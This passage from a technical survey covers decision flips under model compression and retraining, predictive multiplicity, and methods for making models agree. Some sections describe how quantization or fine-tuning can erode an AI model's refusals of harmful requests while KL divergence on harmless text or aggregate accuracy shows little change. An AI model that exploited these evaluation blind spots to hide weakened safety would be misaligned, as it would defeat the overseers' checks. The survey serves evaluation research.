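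Comparing figures from separate reports is riskier, and the Jensen factor is only one reason. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) estimate KL in bits per byte from how differently two models score 10,000 whole texts. Their median is 0.44 for 8-bit quantization, 0.40 for fine-tuning, and 0.12 for training the same model from a different random start. At about four bytes per token, 0.44 bits per byte is around 1.2 nats per token. Felicio's median for rounding weights to 8 bits is 0.0009 nats, more than a thousand times smaller, so a threshold from one study would be useless in the other. The models, texts and compression software differ, but much of the gap presumably comes from the method of estimation.

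Felicio also fixed predictions in advance for two further tests, and some of them failed. One test ran eight of the original models on computer code, which the main study had left out. For all eight, the exponent stayed in its expected range. The ratio of flips to total variation was 0.98–1.05, also within its allowed range, though that range was generous (0.76–1.29). The predictions about KL did worse. In the main study, all nine kinds of alteration had followed nearly the same KL curve, but on code this failed for every model. In the worst case, one kind of alteration was 43% off the curve. A prediction of the conversion factor from $J$ failed for five of the eight models.

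The other test used three new models and included compressed versions of the kind that people deploy. The ratio was in its expected range for 37 of 38 of these, but on code it fell below the registered limit for two of the models, to 0.91 and 0.99. When Felicio used results on one text to predict flips on another, the median errors were 9.5–15.6% for total variation and 34–53% for KL. The total variation error exceeded the registered limit of 10% for one model, so predictions based on it may be off by 10% or more on an unfamiliar kind of text.

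These estimates are useful in speculative decoding, where a small, fast model drafts several tokens and a larger one keeps those consistent with its own predictions. In a widely used serving system, total variation predicted how many drafted tokens the larger model would accept, with average errors of 1.1–2.4%. The errors for KL were 2.5–5.1% on mathematics and about 18–22% on code. Each token choice matters in itself here, whereas in most other settings people care about the answer.

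### From tokens to answers

KL divergence and flip rate don't show whether the changes did any harm. Felicio compared two ways of pruning the same Gemma model. Both gave a KL divergence of 0.10 nats on mathematics problems and almost the same flip rate, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

Nikolić and colleagues studied this gap in 28 quantized versions of a Qwen model and 41 of a Devstral model, using tests of coding, mathematics, tool use and following instructions. They split each change in score into volume (the total number of harmful and beneficial flips) and direction (the share of flips that were beneficial). Across all versions, those with higher KL tended to score lower, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral (−1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00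 and −0.24, neither distinguishable from chance. In that group, KL still correlated with the volume of flips, at 0.94 and 0.55, but had little relation to their direction.

This makes KL a good detector of badly damaged models. Among the more degraded versions, its correlation with the score was −0.80 and −0.94, because large changes to a working model mostly make it worse. But KL is a poor way to choose between two good versions, even when it is measured separately for each prompt. On coding problems that exactly one of two versions solved, the version with the lower KL was the one that solved the problem only 42–49% of the time.

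The drop in correlation to zero may be somewhat overstated. Nikolić and colleagues set the boundary of the near-original group partly by where the correlation stopped being significant, so the result partly reflects how they chose the group. When they redefined the group as versions that kept at least 99% of the original's score, the correlations were still only −0.07 and −0.23. But any group with nearly equal scores has little variation for KL to predict, and these groups had only about 20 members each.

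Total variation can also fail to reflect how many answers change. Qamar and colleagues compressed five models to several levels of precision and measured total variation on the token immediately after each question, but they determined each model's answer by scoring every candidate answer in full. A 4-bit version of Mistral-7B had a total variation of 0.030 on both a test of physical common sense and a test of causal reasoning, yet 4.08% of its answers flipped on the first and 78.47% on the second. Its accuracy on the causal reasoning test fell only from 53.7% to 48.9%. A 2-bit version of a small Llama model had a total variation of 0.280 on a set of yes-or-no questions but no flips, because the original and compressed versions both gave the same answer to every question.

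Qamar and colleagues prove that grouping tokens into answers can never increase total variation. This is consistent with the 78% figure because the proof limits how much probability moves between answers, and when two answers are nearly tied, a small movement can change which one leads. The proof also applies only when the answer is a grouping of the same probabilities that the evaluator measured, and here it wasn't. Refusals are even less directly related to those probabilities, because a grader judges refusal from a whole reply, which depends on hundreds of token choices in sequence. Felicio did not test refusals or let the models write freely, so the near-unit ratio can't be used to convert a total variation into a number of lost refusals.

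### Harmless text and harmful requests

Evaluators often measure KL divergence on encyclopedia articles, which contain no harmful requests. Even a KL divergence of zero on those articles therefore puts no limit on how the changed version responds to harmful requests. In principle, a developer could build a version that matches the baseline exactly on every article but complies with every harmful request.

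The best argument for measuring KL on ordinary text is that compression is not very selective about what it changes. If it acts much like random noise, a compressed version with a large KL on articles has probably also changed on harmful requests. A small KL is much less reassuring, because the relationship between KL and flips varied substantially even between harmless texts. Kishino and colleagues found that a fresh sample from the same collection gave nearly the same pattern of KLs, but they did not examine other kinds of text. Fine-tuning is a harder case than compression, because its training data can concentrate the change on particular kinds of request.

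An evaluator can at least measure KL on harmful requests. *DataShield* (2026), which studies fine-tuning data that looks harmless but weakens a model's safety, compares fine-tuned models with the original, token by token, on such requests. Models fine-tuned on the examples it rated least risky stayed close to the original. KL on harmful requests is more relevant than KL on encyclopedia articles, but it still doesn't distinguish a model that refuses more from one that refuses less.

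KL divergence also depends on which replies it is measured on. If the evaluator uses the baseline's stored refusals, both versions will probably predict similar tokens for most of the reply after "I can't help with", even if the changed version would never have opened that way. Averaging over the whole reply then dilutes the difference at the opening. Reporting KL separately for the opening tokens would avoid this. To find out how many refusals were lost, the evaluator has to generate replies from both versions and compare the decisions.

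## Why close decisions flip and why the changes cancel

A model that chooses between options scores each one and picks the highest. Quantization rounds the model's weights, which moves all the scores a little. The decision flips if the second-highest score overtakes the highest. The likelihood of a flip depends on the margin, which is the gap between those two scores before quantization.

Suppose the disturbance adds a random amount to a margin $m$, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The decision flips if that amount is below $-m$, so

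$$\Pr(\text{flip}) = \Phi(-m/s),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. An exact tie flips half the time. The table applies the formula to 1,000 invented decisions, most of them clear-cut.

| Margin | Chance of a flip | Number of decisions | Expected flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5$s$ | 30.9% | 50 | 15.4 |
| 1$s$ | 15.9% | 50 | 7.9 |
| 2$s$ | 2.3% | 100 | 2.3 |
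| 3$s$ | 0.13% | 800 | 1.1 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 26.7 |

The closest 100 decisions account for 87% of the expected flips. If 200 decisions were that close and only 700 were at 3$s$, the expected total would rise to about 50. Another 800 decisions at 3$s$ would add only one flip.

Felicio proves that for a small disturbance, the share of decisions that flip depends only on how crowded the margins are near zero. If each band of width $s$ near zero contains 5% of all decisions, about 0.4 × 5%, or 2%, of decisions flip.

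### Near-ties in real models

The formula predicts flip rates well when margins are small. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) examines about 100,000 token choices in each of two *diffusion* language models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Choices with a margin below 0.1 flipped 47% of the time in one model and 51% in the other, close to the 50% expected for a tie. With $s$ fitted to the data, the predicted flip rates were off by 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points on average.

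Confident decisions rarely flip. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), one model gave its answer a probability below 70% on 16.3% of questions, and those questions accounted for 86–100% of the flips, depending on the compression format. A 4-bit version flipped the answer on only 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the original was at least 90% confident.

The share of near-ties depends on the test set as well as the model. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) studies a small model that picks from a list of options. Among cases like those in the model's training data, only 4% had a leading option less than 2.7 times as likely as the runner-up, and 4-bit rounding flipped 4.3% of decisions. On unfamiliar public benchmarks, 59% of cases were that close and 21.4% of decisions flipped. A flip rate measured on familiar cases can therefore be far too low for unfamiliar ones.

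In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) tested the formula more strictly by measuring $s$ directly instead of fitting it to the flips. They quantized reward models, which score a chatbot's replies so that a developer can train the chatbot or select its best answer. Each decision was a choice between two replies, and the margin was the difference in their scores. In all 30 combinations of model and 4-bit format, 89–100% of flips had margins below 2$s$. The share of all decisions with margins below 2$s$ was 24.9% for a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters and 7.0% for one with 8 billion, which helps explain why the smaller models flipped more often.

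The formula predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations, typically by 20–45%. It was less accurate for chatbots asked to judge which of two replies was better. For one small judge, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did, partly because decisions with margins of 3$s$ to 5$s$ flipped, though a Gaussian disturbance would have flipped almost none of them. An evaluator can use margins to find the decisions most likely to flip, but should count the flips to learn how many there are.

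A decision that is wrong by a wide margin also tends to stay the same. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) uses this to explain why quantized AI agents mostly make more of the mistakes that the originals already made. For example, a Gemma model that sometimes invented tools at full precision did so more often after quantization. The paper argues that a high error rate at full precision is a sign of many near-ties. A low error rate is a less dependable sign that near-ties are few, since two Qwen models that started with error rates of 0.26% and 0.38% saw them rise by 0.95 and 0.09 points, respectively.

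### The demonstration in compressed language models

Dutta and colleagues showed in 2024 that flips in compressed language models can largely cancel out. They compressed chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families, with 6 to 70 billion parameters, and compared each with its 16-bit original. Their main comparison covered six quantization schemes and seven tests. Accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original's, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only one scheme, which kept weights at 8 bits and intermediate results at 16, produced few flips.

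Other kinds of compression had similar effects. As Dutta and colleagues deleted more of a Llama model's final layers, flips rose almost linearly while accuracy barely moved. Harder tests also produced more flips. One 4-bit scheme flipped 8–16% of answers on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test, but 3–6% on an easier test of physical common sense.

Compression corrects about as many wrong answers as it spoils right ones, and the corrections are harder to explain than the losses. The original models usually had more right answers than wrong ones. On MMLU, changing a right answer to any of the three other options makes it wrong, while only one of the three other options corrects a wrong answer.

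Dutta and colleagues found the explanation in the margins. On MMLU, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model led by an average of 0.758 in probability when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Its wrong answers were therefore easier to dislodge. The same was true of every model and scheme in this table, which gives the percentage of right answers that changed, followed by the percentage of wrong answers that changed:

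| Scheme | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | Yi 6B | Yi 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, bitsandbytes | 4.7 / 7.9 | 3.2 / 7.7 | 3.0 / 7.2 | 2.8 / 9.1 | 1.6 / 7.8 |
| 8-bit, SmoothQuant | 16.9 / 24.5 | 9.3 / 17.2 | 3.1 / 8.2 | 28.7 / 45.9 | 36.4 / 55.2 |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 9.3 / 15.3 | 6.1 / 14.4 | 3.7 / 9.5 | 8.6 / 20.7 | 5.8 / 18.4 |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 8.5 / 14.9 | 6.0 / 14.6 | 3.8 / 9.5 | 6.8 / 17.6 | 3.4 / 12.7 |
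| 4-bit, bitsandbytes | 12.8 / 19.9 | 8.7 / 16.9 | 5.0 / 13.2 | 10.3 / 23.9 | 6.0 / 19.4 |

As an illustration, if the 70-billion-parameter Llama model originally got 600 of 1,000 questions right, under the last scheme it would lose 5.0% of those, or 30. Of its 400 wrong answers, 13.2%, or 53, would change. If a third of those became correct, it would gain 18 and accuracy would fall by 1.2 points. In practice the share is usually higher than a third, because the remaining options are not equally likely. If half became correct, it would gain 26 and accuracy would fall by only 0.4 points, although 56 answers would have flipped between right and wrong.

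### Why confident answers don't upset the balance

The formula also explains why having many more right decisions than wrong ones need not lead to many more losses than gains. With two options, let the margin be the score of the right option minus the score of the wrong one, so that right decisions have positive margins and wrong decisions have negative ones. A small disturbance can flip only decisions with margins near zero. If about as many margins lie just above zero as just below it, about as many decisions flip from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Confident right answers don't affect the count because their margins are too large to change sign.

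Let $f(m)$ be the density of decisions at margin $m$, and $f'(0)$ its slope at zero. For a small disturbance with no preferred direction,

$$\text{flip rate} \approx 0.8\, f(0)\, s, \qquad \text{loss of accuracy} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} f'(0)\, s^2.$$

The loss in accuracy depends on how many more decisions lie near the line on the correct side than on the wrong side. Halving the disturbance $s$ halves the flips but cuts the loss to a quarter, so mild compression can change many decisions with almost no effect on accuracy.

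Shewale and colleagues' data fit this moderately well. When they switched from one 4-bit format to a coarser one, $s$ rose in all six models of their main family. In four of the six, accuracy loss grew by a larger factor than the flip rate. The other two may not mean much, because some of the accuracy changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

In one of their reward models, the flips almost completely cancelled. Quantization caused 60 harmful flips and 59 beneficial ones among 2,985 decisions, so accuracy only fell from 88.41% to 88.38%. The unfamiliar questions in *Sirius-Tiamat* show a similar pattern. Of the 171 answers that changed under 4-bit rounding, 52 went from right to wrong, 48 went from wrong to right, and the rest went from one wrong option to another. Image classifiers behave this way too. Kiselev (2026) reports in *Boundary-Aware Quantization* that 6-bit rounding changed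 5.3% of one classifier's decisions, and 24.5% of those with low margins, while accuracy fell by only 0.29 points.

### When the changes don't cancel

Changes for the worse can cancel out only if the model also has wrong decisions that can become right. If a model refuses 990 of 1,000 harmful requests, at most 10 can flip from compliance to refusal, so more than 10 flips from refusal to compliance must lower the refusal rate.

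Shewale and colleagues found a similar imbalance with deliberately misleading answers. They gave reward models one correct solution to a mathematics problem and three persuasive wrong ones. Before quantization, the four smaller models in the main family ranked a wrong solution first on only 5–7% of problems, so there were few errors to correct. Across those four models, the coarser 4-bit format caused 146 harmful flips and 54 beneficial ones. The imbalance largely disappeared when they made the wrong solutions even more persuasive. They suggest that the original models were now wrong by wide margins, so quantization had few correct choices to reverse.

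A shortage of wrong decisions can't explain every imbalance. Another family of reward models was also right most of the time before quantization, yet the finer 4-bit format caused 13 harmful flips and 41 beneficial ones on the same misleading problems. Quantization seems to have shifted these models' margins towards the correct answer. Shewale and colleagues could not reliably use the direction of such effects on one set of problems to predict their direction on another.

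### Why perplexity can stay the same

Perplexity can hide changes in the same way, because it averages log-probabilities and random changes to them mostly cancel. If these changes are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over 10,000 tokens typically moves by about $0.5/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.005$, which changes a perplexity of 10 by about 0.05. But raising or lowering a single token's log-probability by 0.5 multiplies or divides its probability by 1.65, which is enough to reverse many near-ties.

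Dutta and colleagues base their comparison of quantization to symmetric noise on a plot of these changes for each token in an encyclopedia text under four quantization schemes. The symmetry can't be exact, because a token's probability of 99.9% can fall a long way but can barely rise. Random noise in the raw scores would therefore raise perplexity slightly on average.

### Noise, shrinkage or a common push

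*Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* (Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama, 2026) challenged the idea that quantization acts like random noise. According to *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026), the study covered 16 models and found that quantization instead shrinks margins, more for some kinds of decision than for others. *Sirius-Tiamat* gives the study's formula as $m' \approx c\,m + b$, where $m$ is the margin before quantization, $m'$ is the margin after it, and $c$ is usually below one.

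Shrinkage alone can't flip a decision. If every margin is halved, a lead of 0.2 becomes 0.1, and the same option still wins. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, deleting eight layers reduced the slope $c$ to 0.11, yet only 2.4% of decisions flipped. But shrinkage makes it easier for noise to flip decisions. A decision with a margin of 2$s$ flips 2.3% of the time without shrinkage and 15.9% of the time if the margin is first halved.

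When *Sirius-Tiamat* tested the formula on rounded weights, the slope $c$ stayed between 0.95 and 1.01, so margins hardly shrank in proportion to their size. At each bit width, they fell by a roughly constant amount, which grew from 0.02 at 8 bits to 1.23 at 3 bits. The random variation around that fall also grew. Noise alone could produce some of the fall, because with several options, the strongest rival after a disturbance is often one that the disturbance happened to favour.

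Shewale and colleagues found that how much margins shrink depends on the format. In their smallest reward model, margins on the misleading problems shrank by 41% under the coarser 4-bit format but by only 9% under the finer one. Even so, a version of the formula that allowed for shrinkage and a constant shift predicted flips better than a noise-only version in only 17 of the 30 combinations.

Refusals may depart further from the noise model. According to Kaya, *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips under Post-Training Quantization* (Razan and Shivam, 2026) compared random noise in the weights with real 4-bit rounding error, using margins on the first token of a reply. The noise model predicted too few flips, although the refusals that broke were the ones with the smallest margins at full precision, as the margin account implies. On ordinary text, by contrast, Felicio found that random noise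 in the token scores produced 14% more flips than real compression with the same KL divergence.

One possible reason for the difference is that the same rounding error acts on every prompt once the model has been quantized. Its effects may vary in direction across unrelated texts, but it may shift requests that a model refuses for similar reasons in the same direction, and those shifts would not cancel. Kaya's experiments support this, since reversing the sign of the rounding error tended to reverse its effect on refusals.

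### How similar margins lead to a sudden collapse

Xu and colleagues use the margin formula to explain why a model can keep nearly all its refusals as precision falls and then suddenly lose most of them. They assume a model refuses when a weighted sum of its internal activations exceeds a threshold, and the margin is the excess over that threshold. Gaussian noise in the activations gives each refused prompt a flip probability of $\Phi(-m/s)$. Averaging this probability over all refused prompts gives the share of refusals lost.

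They prove that if the margins are concentrated near some value, the losses go from negligible to substantial over a narrow range of $s$ around that value. The table compares refusals that all have a margin of 1 with refusals whose margins are spread evenly from 0 to 10:

| Noise $s$ | Refusals lost if all margins are 1 | Refusals lost if margins run from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 1.2% |
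| 0.6 | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 6.0% |

When a developer lowers the precision in stages, losses grow in proportion to the noise if the margins are evenly spread, but appear with almost no warning if the margins are identical. If the baseline already refused nearly every harmful request, few beneficial flips offset these losses.

Xu and colleagues suggest that margins are more alike when refusal depends on a single layer of the model than when many layers contribute independently. They present this as an intuition, and their measurements give it mixed support. Yi-1.5-9B, in which many layers affect refusal, lost 5.4% of its refusals with a 4-bit key-value cache, 20.1% at 3 bits and 83.1% at 2 bits. But Mistral-7B, which they put in the same category, went from losing 17.1% of its refusals at 3 bits to losing 79.9% at 2 bits.

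The noise model also can't explain the largest collapses. Gemma-2 lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits. Zero-mean noise of any strength can flip at most half of a set of refusals. Going from 3 bits to 2 makes the rounding steps about 2.3 times as large, and if all the margins were equal, the formula would predict a rise from 0.8% to only about 15%. To reach 91.8% with equal margins and Gaussian noise, quantization would have to push the average margin to 1.4$s$ below zero, on the side of compliance.

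## Models with equal calibration or accuracy that disagree about the same case

Compression changes a model only slightly, so most of the decisions it flips were already close. But two separately trained models can reach opposite decisions by wide margins, even if they are equally accurate and both perfectly calibrated.

### What calibration measures

A risk model $f$ gives each case $x$ a probability that some outcome will occur. Let $y$ be 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The model is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability $p$ that it gives,

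$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid f(x) = p) = p.$$

In other words, its predicted risks match the observed rates. To measure how far a model falls short of this, evaluators usually sort cases into bins by predicted probability and compute the *expected calibration error* (ECE):

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\left|\bar p_k - \bar y_k\right|.$$

Bin $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ cases, $\bar p_k$ is the average prediction in that bin, and $\bar y_k$ is the share of its cases in which the outcome occurred. A model that gives every patient the average risk has an ECE of zero, although it is useless for deciding whom to treat.

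### Two calibrated models that disagree about half the patients

Suppose two yes/no traits divide a hospital's patients into four equal groups. Model A uses only the first trait. Half the patients with that trait have a 90% risk and half have a 50% risk, so A predicts 70% for all of them. Of the patients without it, half have a 50% risk and half have a 10% risk, so A predicts 30% for all of them. Model B does the same with the second trait.

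| Group | True risk | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both traits | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| First trait only | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Second trait only | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Neither trait | 10% | 30% | 30% |

Both models have an ECE of zero. If the hospital treats everyone whose predicted risk is above 50%, each model flags half the patients and is right 70% of the time. Yet they disagree about everyone in the two middle rows, who make up half of all patients. If the hospital replaced A with B, 25% of its decisions would go from right to wrong and another 25% from wrong to right.

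In each of these flips, both models favour their own answer by 70% to 30%, so an evaluator who looked only for near-ties would miss them all.

A model that used both traits could give every patient the true risk. Its average squared error, known as the *Brier score*, would be 0.17, compared with 0.21 for A and B. Accuracy would not show this improvement. It would still be 70%, because any yes-or-no prediction for a patient with a 50% risk has an even chance of being wrong.

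### The set of near-equally good models

In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) gave the name *predictive multiplicity* to cases where models that perform almost equally well make conflicting predictions. They start with a baseline model $h_0$ and consider every model of the same type whose error rate is at most $\epsilon$ higher. Researchers often call this collection the *Rashomon set*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

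Marx and colleagues measure the conflict within the set in two ways:

$$\text{discrepancy} = \max_{h}\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)],$$

$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\, \max_{h}\, \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)].$$

Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that switching to a single other model in the set could change. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one model in the set. Marx and colleagues give an example of four classifiers that each get 75 of 100 cases right. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, so discrepancy is 50%. Whichever classifier is in use, at least one of the others gives a different answer for each case, so ambiguity is 100%.

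They also computed both measures for simple models trained on COMPAS, a dataset about whether criminal defendants reoffend. Switching to a model with 1% lower accuracy could change the predictions for over 17% of people, and the choice of model affected the predictions for 44%. These figures are maximums, because the method searches the set for the model whose predictions differ most. A developer who retrained a model in the ordinary way would probably see fewer flips.

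As with refusal rates, the flip rate on a yes-or-no decision can't exceed the sum of the two models' error rates. Models A and B were each wrong about 30% of patients, so they could have disagreed about at most 60%.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) applies the same idea to probabilities. It defines ambiguity as the share of people whose risk estimate would change by at least a chosen amount under a competing model. If a developer made no prediction wherever competing models differed by that much, this share of people would get no prediction.

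Such conflicts are hard to justify to the people affected. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of a model denying an applicant a loan that an equally accurate model would have approved. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites earlier research which found that imposing rules meant to make models fairer to groups can make decisions about individuals more arbitrary.

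### Using retraining to anticipate flips

In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024), Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues asked whether disagreement among current models can show which decisions a future update will flip. They trained neural networks on census, credit and mortgage data, varying only the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and other random choices in training. They then simulated a small update, in which the training set grew from 95% of the data to all of it, and a large one, in which it doubled.

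For a standard network, the random seed affected the decision in 2.1–5.3% of test cases. The small update flipped 0.7–2.9% of decisions and the large one 4.2–5.8%, while a standard measure of how well the network ranks cases stayed at 0.89. Of the decisions flipped by the small update, 73–85% had already varied with the seed, compared with 47–68% for the large update. Retraining a model a few times can identify most of the people whom a small update might affect, but it misses many of those affected by a large one.

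A network designed to estimate its own uncertainty was less stable than the standard network, and the random seed affected 10–14% of its decisions. Its uncertainty estimates helped identify its own unstable cases, but not the standard network's. Watson-Daniels and colleagues also prove that deploying a different run of the same random training procedure doesn't reduce the expected number of flips at the next update.

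### Retraining clinical models 100 times

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, propose measuring this instability separately for each patient. They train a model $B$ times and compare its decisions about the patient across every pair of runs. The *empirical decision flip rate* is the share of pairs that disagree:

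$$\text{eDFR}(x) = \frac{2}{B(B-1)} \sum_{b < b'} \mathbf{1}[d_b(x) \neq d_{b'}(x)],$$

where $d_b(x)$ is the decision from run $b$. If 27 of 100 runs flag a patient, the rate is 2 × 27 × 73 / (100 × 99), or about 40%. With 100 runs it can't go much above 50%, which it reaches when half the runs flag the patient, so a rate of 40% is close to the worst possible. A companion measure gives the width of the range that contains the middle 95% of the patient's predicted risks.

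Miller and Blume first used simulated patients, whose true risks they knew. They trained each model 100 times and tested it on 10,000 patients, with a decision threshold of about 53%. They drew a new training sample for every run in some experiments, and in others kept the sample fixed and changed only the random seed. Average performance barely differed between models. With 5,000 training patients and a new sample for each run, all were 74.0–74.1% accurate.

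The table shows the results for patients with true risks of 40–50%, just below the threshold. It compares logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with a neural network that has two hidden layers.

| What changed between runs | Range of predicted risk, logistic | Range, network | Flip rate, logistic | Flip rate, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sample of 500 | 26 points | 49 points | 30.4% | 39.8% |
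| Training sample of 5,000 | 8 points | 15 points | 10.4% | 15.5% |
| Seed only, 500 patients | 0 | 14 points | 0% | 6.2% |
| Seed only, 5,000 patients | 0 | 9 points | 0% | 6.9% |

With 500 training patients, the network's estimate for the same person could vary by almost half the scale. Flips were concentrated near the threshold, as the margin account predicts. For patients with true risks of 20–30%, the network's flip rate never exceeded 2.2%.

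Changing the seed seems to have a smaller effect than drawing a new training sample, although Miller and Blume describe the two effects as comparable. In their results, changing the seed produced a range less than a third as wide as changing the sample did with 500 patients, and about 60% as wide with 5,000. The seed also affects models other than neural networks. When Miller and Blume trained logistic regression on 5,000 patients with a method that involves randomness, changing the seed gave a flip rate of 10.1%, higher than the network's 6.9%.

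They then used data from GUSTO-I, a clinical trial of heart attack treatments, to predict which patients would die within 30 days. About 7% did, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would have been about 93% accurate. The networks' estimates again varied more than those of logistic regression, but much of the variation was among high-risk patients, whose predicted risk was far above the 7% threshold for action. A patient whose predicted risk moves from 30% to 45% gets the same decision, although the change may affect how much a doctor trusts the number.

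Miller and Blume reasonably recommend choosing the more stable model when accuracy is similar, but a stable decision can still be arbitrary. Logistic regression trained deterministically on a fixed sample gives the same answer every time, yet a new sample of 500 patients produced a flip rate of 30.4% near the threshold. Models A and B would also be perfectly stable if the hospital retrained each on the same trait. Someone checking for arbitrary decisions has to vary the choices a developer could reasonably have made differently, including the training data and inputs as well as the seed.

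### What multicalibration fixes

*Multicalibration*, a stricter requirement than calibration that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, rules out both A and B. It requires a model to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, as well as overall. Suppose the list includes patients with the first trait. Model B predicts a 70% risk for half of them and 30% for the other half, an average of 50%, but 70% of them have the outcome, so B fails. A fails the same check on patients with the second trait. If the list contains the patients with and without each trait, only the true risks in the table pass.

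Multicalibration guarantees calibration only for the groups on a chosen list. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) explains that two models can both be multicalibrated and still disagree substantially about individuals, because the groups may not separate the people whose predictions differ. Listing every individual as a group of one would resolve the disagreement, but checking calibration would then require many observations of each possible individual.

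Different accounts of an individual's risk can fit the data perfectly. Roth and colleagues imagine a place where it rains on a random half of days. One forecaster believes each day has a 50% chance of rain. Another believes the weather was fixed at the beginning of time, so each day's chance is either 0% or 100%. The record of wet and dry days can't show which forecaster is right.

### Making two models agree

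Roth and colleagues prove that two people who accept the same data don't have to leave a large disagreement standing. Their procedure, called *Reconcile*, uses the disagreement itself to find errors. Suppose two models' predictions differ by more than $\epsilon$ for at least a share $\alpha$ of people. The procedure works like this:

1. Separate the people in dispute into those for whom model A's prediction is higher and those for whom model B's is higher.
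2. In each group, compare both models' average predictions with the observed rate of the outcome. The averages differ by more than $\epsilon$, so at least one of them must be wrong.
3. Take the model and group with the largest discrepancy, allowing for the group's size, and shift that model's predictions for the group so that their average matches the observed rate.
4. Repeat until the models differ by more than $\epsilon$ for fewer than a share $\alpha$ of people.

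Each correction lowers the squared error of the model it changes, so the process must end. It takes at most $16(B_1+B_2)/(\alpha\epsilon^2)$ corrections, where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the initial Brier scores.

The hospital example needs only four corrections. A and B each change their prediction to 50% for patients with only the first trait and for patients with only the second. Both models then predict 70%, 50%, 50% and 30% for the four groups, so they agree about every patient, and their Brier scores have improved from 0.21 to 0.19. But they still underestimate the 90% group and overestimate the 10% group by 20 points each, because they never disagreed about those patients. Their ECE has worsened from zero to 10 points. Roth and colleagues stress that the procedure guarantees that the models will agree, but not that they will be right.

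The theorem doesn't contradict Marx and colleagues, who considered only models of a fixed type. A reconciled model may not belong to that type. For example, reconciling two simple scoring rules can produce a rule with a list of exceptions. This may be unacceptable if the developer chose simple scoring rules because people could understand them.

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran the first tests of Reconcile, on five datasets about crime, income and credit. Pairs of models quickly converged to almost identical predictions. When the procedure was applied to a larger collection of models, one model that was accurate for a sizeable minority group was enough to improve the others for that group, which simple averaging doesn't guarantee. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* also works through pairs of models,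 starting with those that disagree most, but its corrections trade some accuracy for agreement.

Two models can nearly agree on a probability and still lead to different decisions. If one model's estimate is 49% and the other's is 51%, the estimates fall on opposite sides of a 50% threshold. According to Behzad and colleagues, Du and colleagues extended the method in 2024 so that the models also agree on the best action for each person.

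The models will still disagree about a few people. Roth and colleagues call one of them Kasey, who has little reason to care that the models agree about 99% of other people. Roth and colleagues suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts or using whichever prediction is more favourable to the person, which is practical because there are so few cases. A developer with two equally good classifiers for dangerous requests could similarly send the requests on which they disagree to human reviewers. Reconcile would be harder to use there because it requires reliable labels for which requests were dangerous.

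### Flips when a new model replaces an old one

The models compared so far have been alternatives to each other. When one model replaces another, users experience their disagreement as a change. The negative flip rates below are shares of all cases, not just those the old model got right.

Better models still cause negative flips. Yan and colleagues found that replacing AlexNet, an early image classifier, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 made about 3% of images go from right to wrong. Since a model with fewer errors has fewer chances to cause negative flips, they also divide the negative flip rate by the rate that would occur if the two models' errors were unrelated:

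$$\text{relative rate} = \frac{\text{negative flip rate}}{(1 - e_{\text{old}})\, e_{\text{new}}},$$

where $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are the error rates. When they trained the same small network twice, the relative rate was 30%, so the two runs shared many errors but far from all.

### Training the new model to copy the old one

Yan and colleagues used *positive-congruent training*, which aims to reduce both errors and negative flips. Their main method, *focal distillation*, penalizes the new model for departing from the old model's outputs, with a penalty six times as large on training images that the old model classified correctly. They compared it with ordinary distillation, which applies the same penalty to all images, and with ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks.

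| How they trained the second network | Error rate | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normally | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| Ordinary distillation | 31.1% | 3.9% |
| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| Ensembles of 16, for both old and new | 26.0% | 1.7% |

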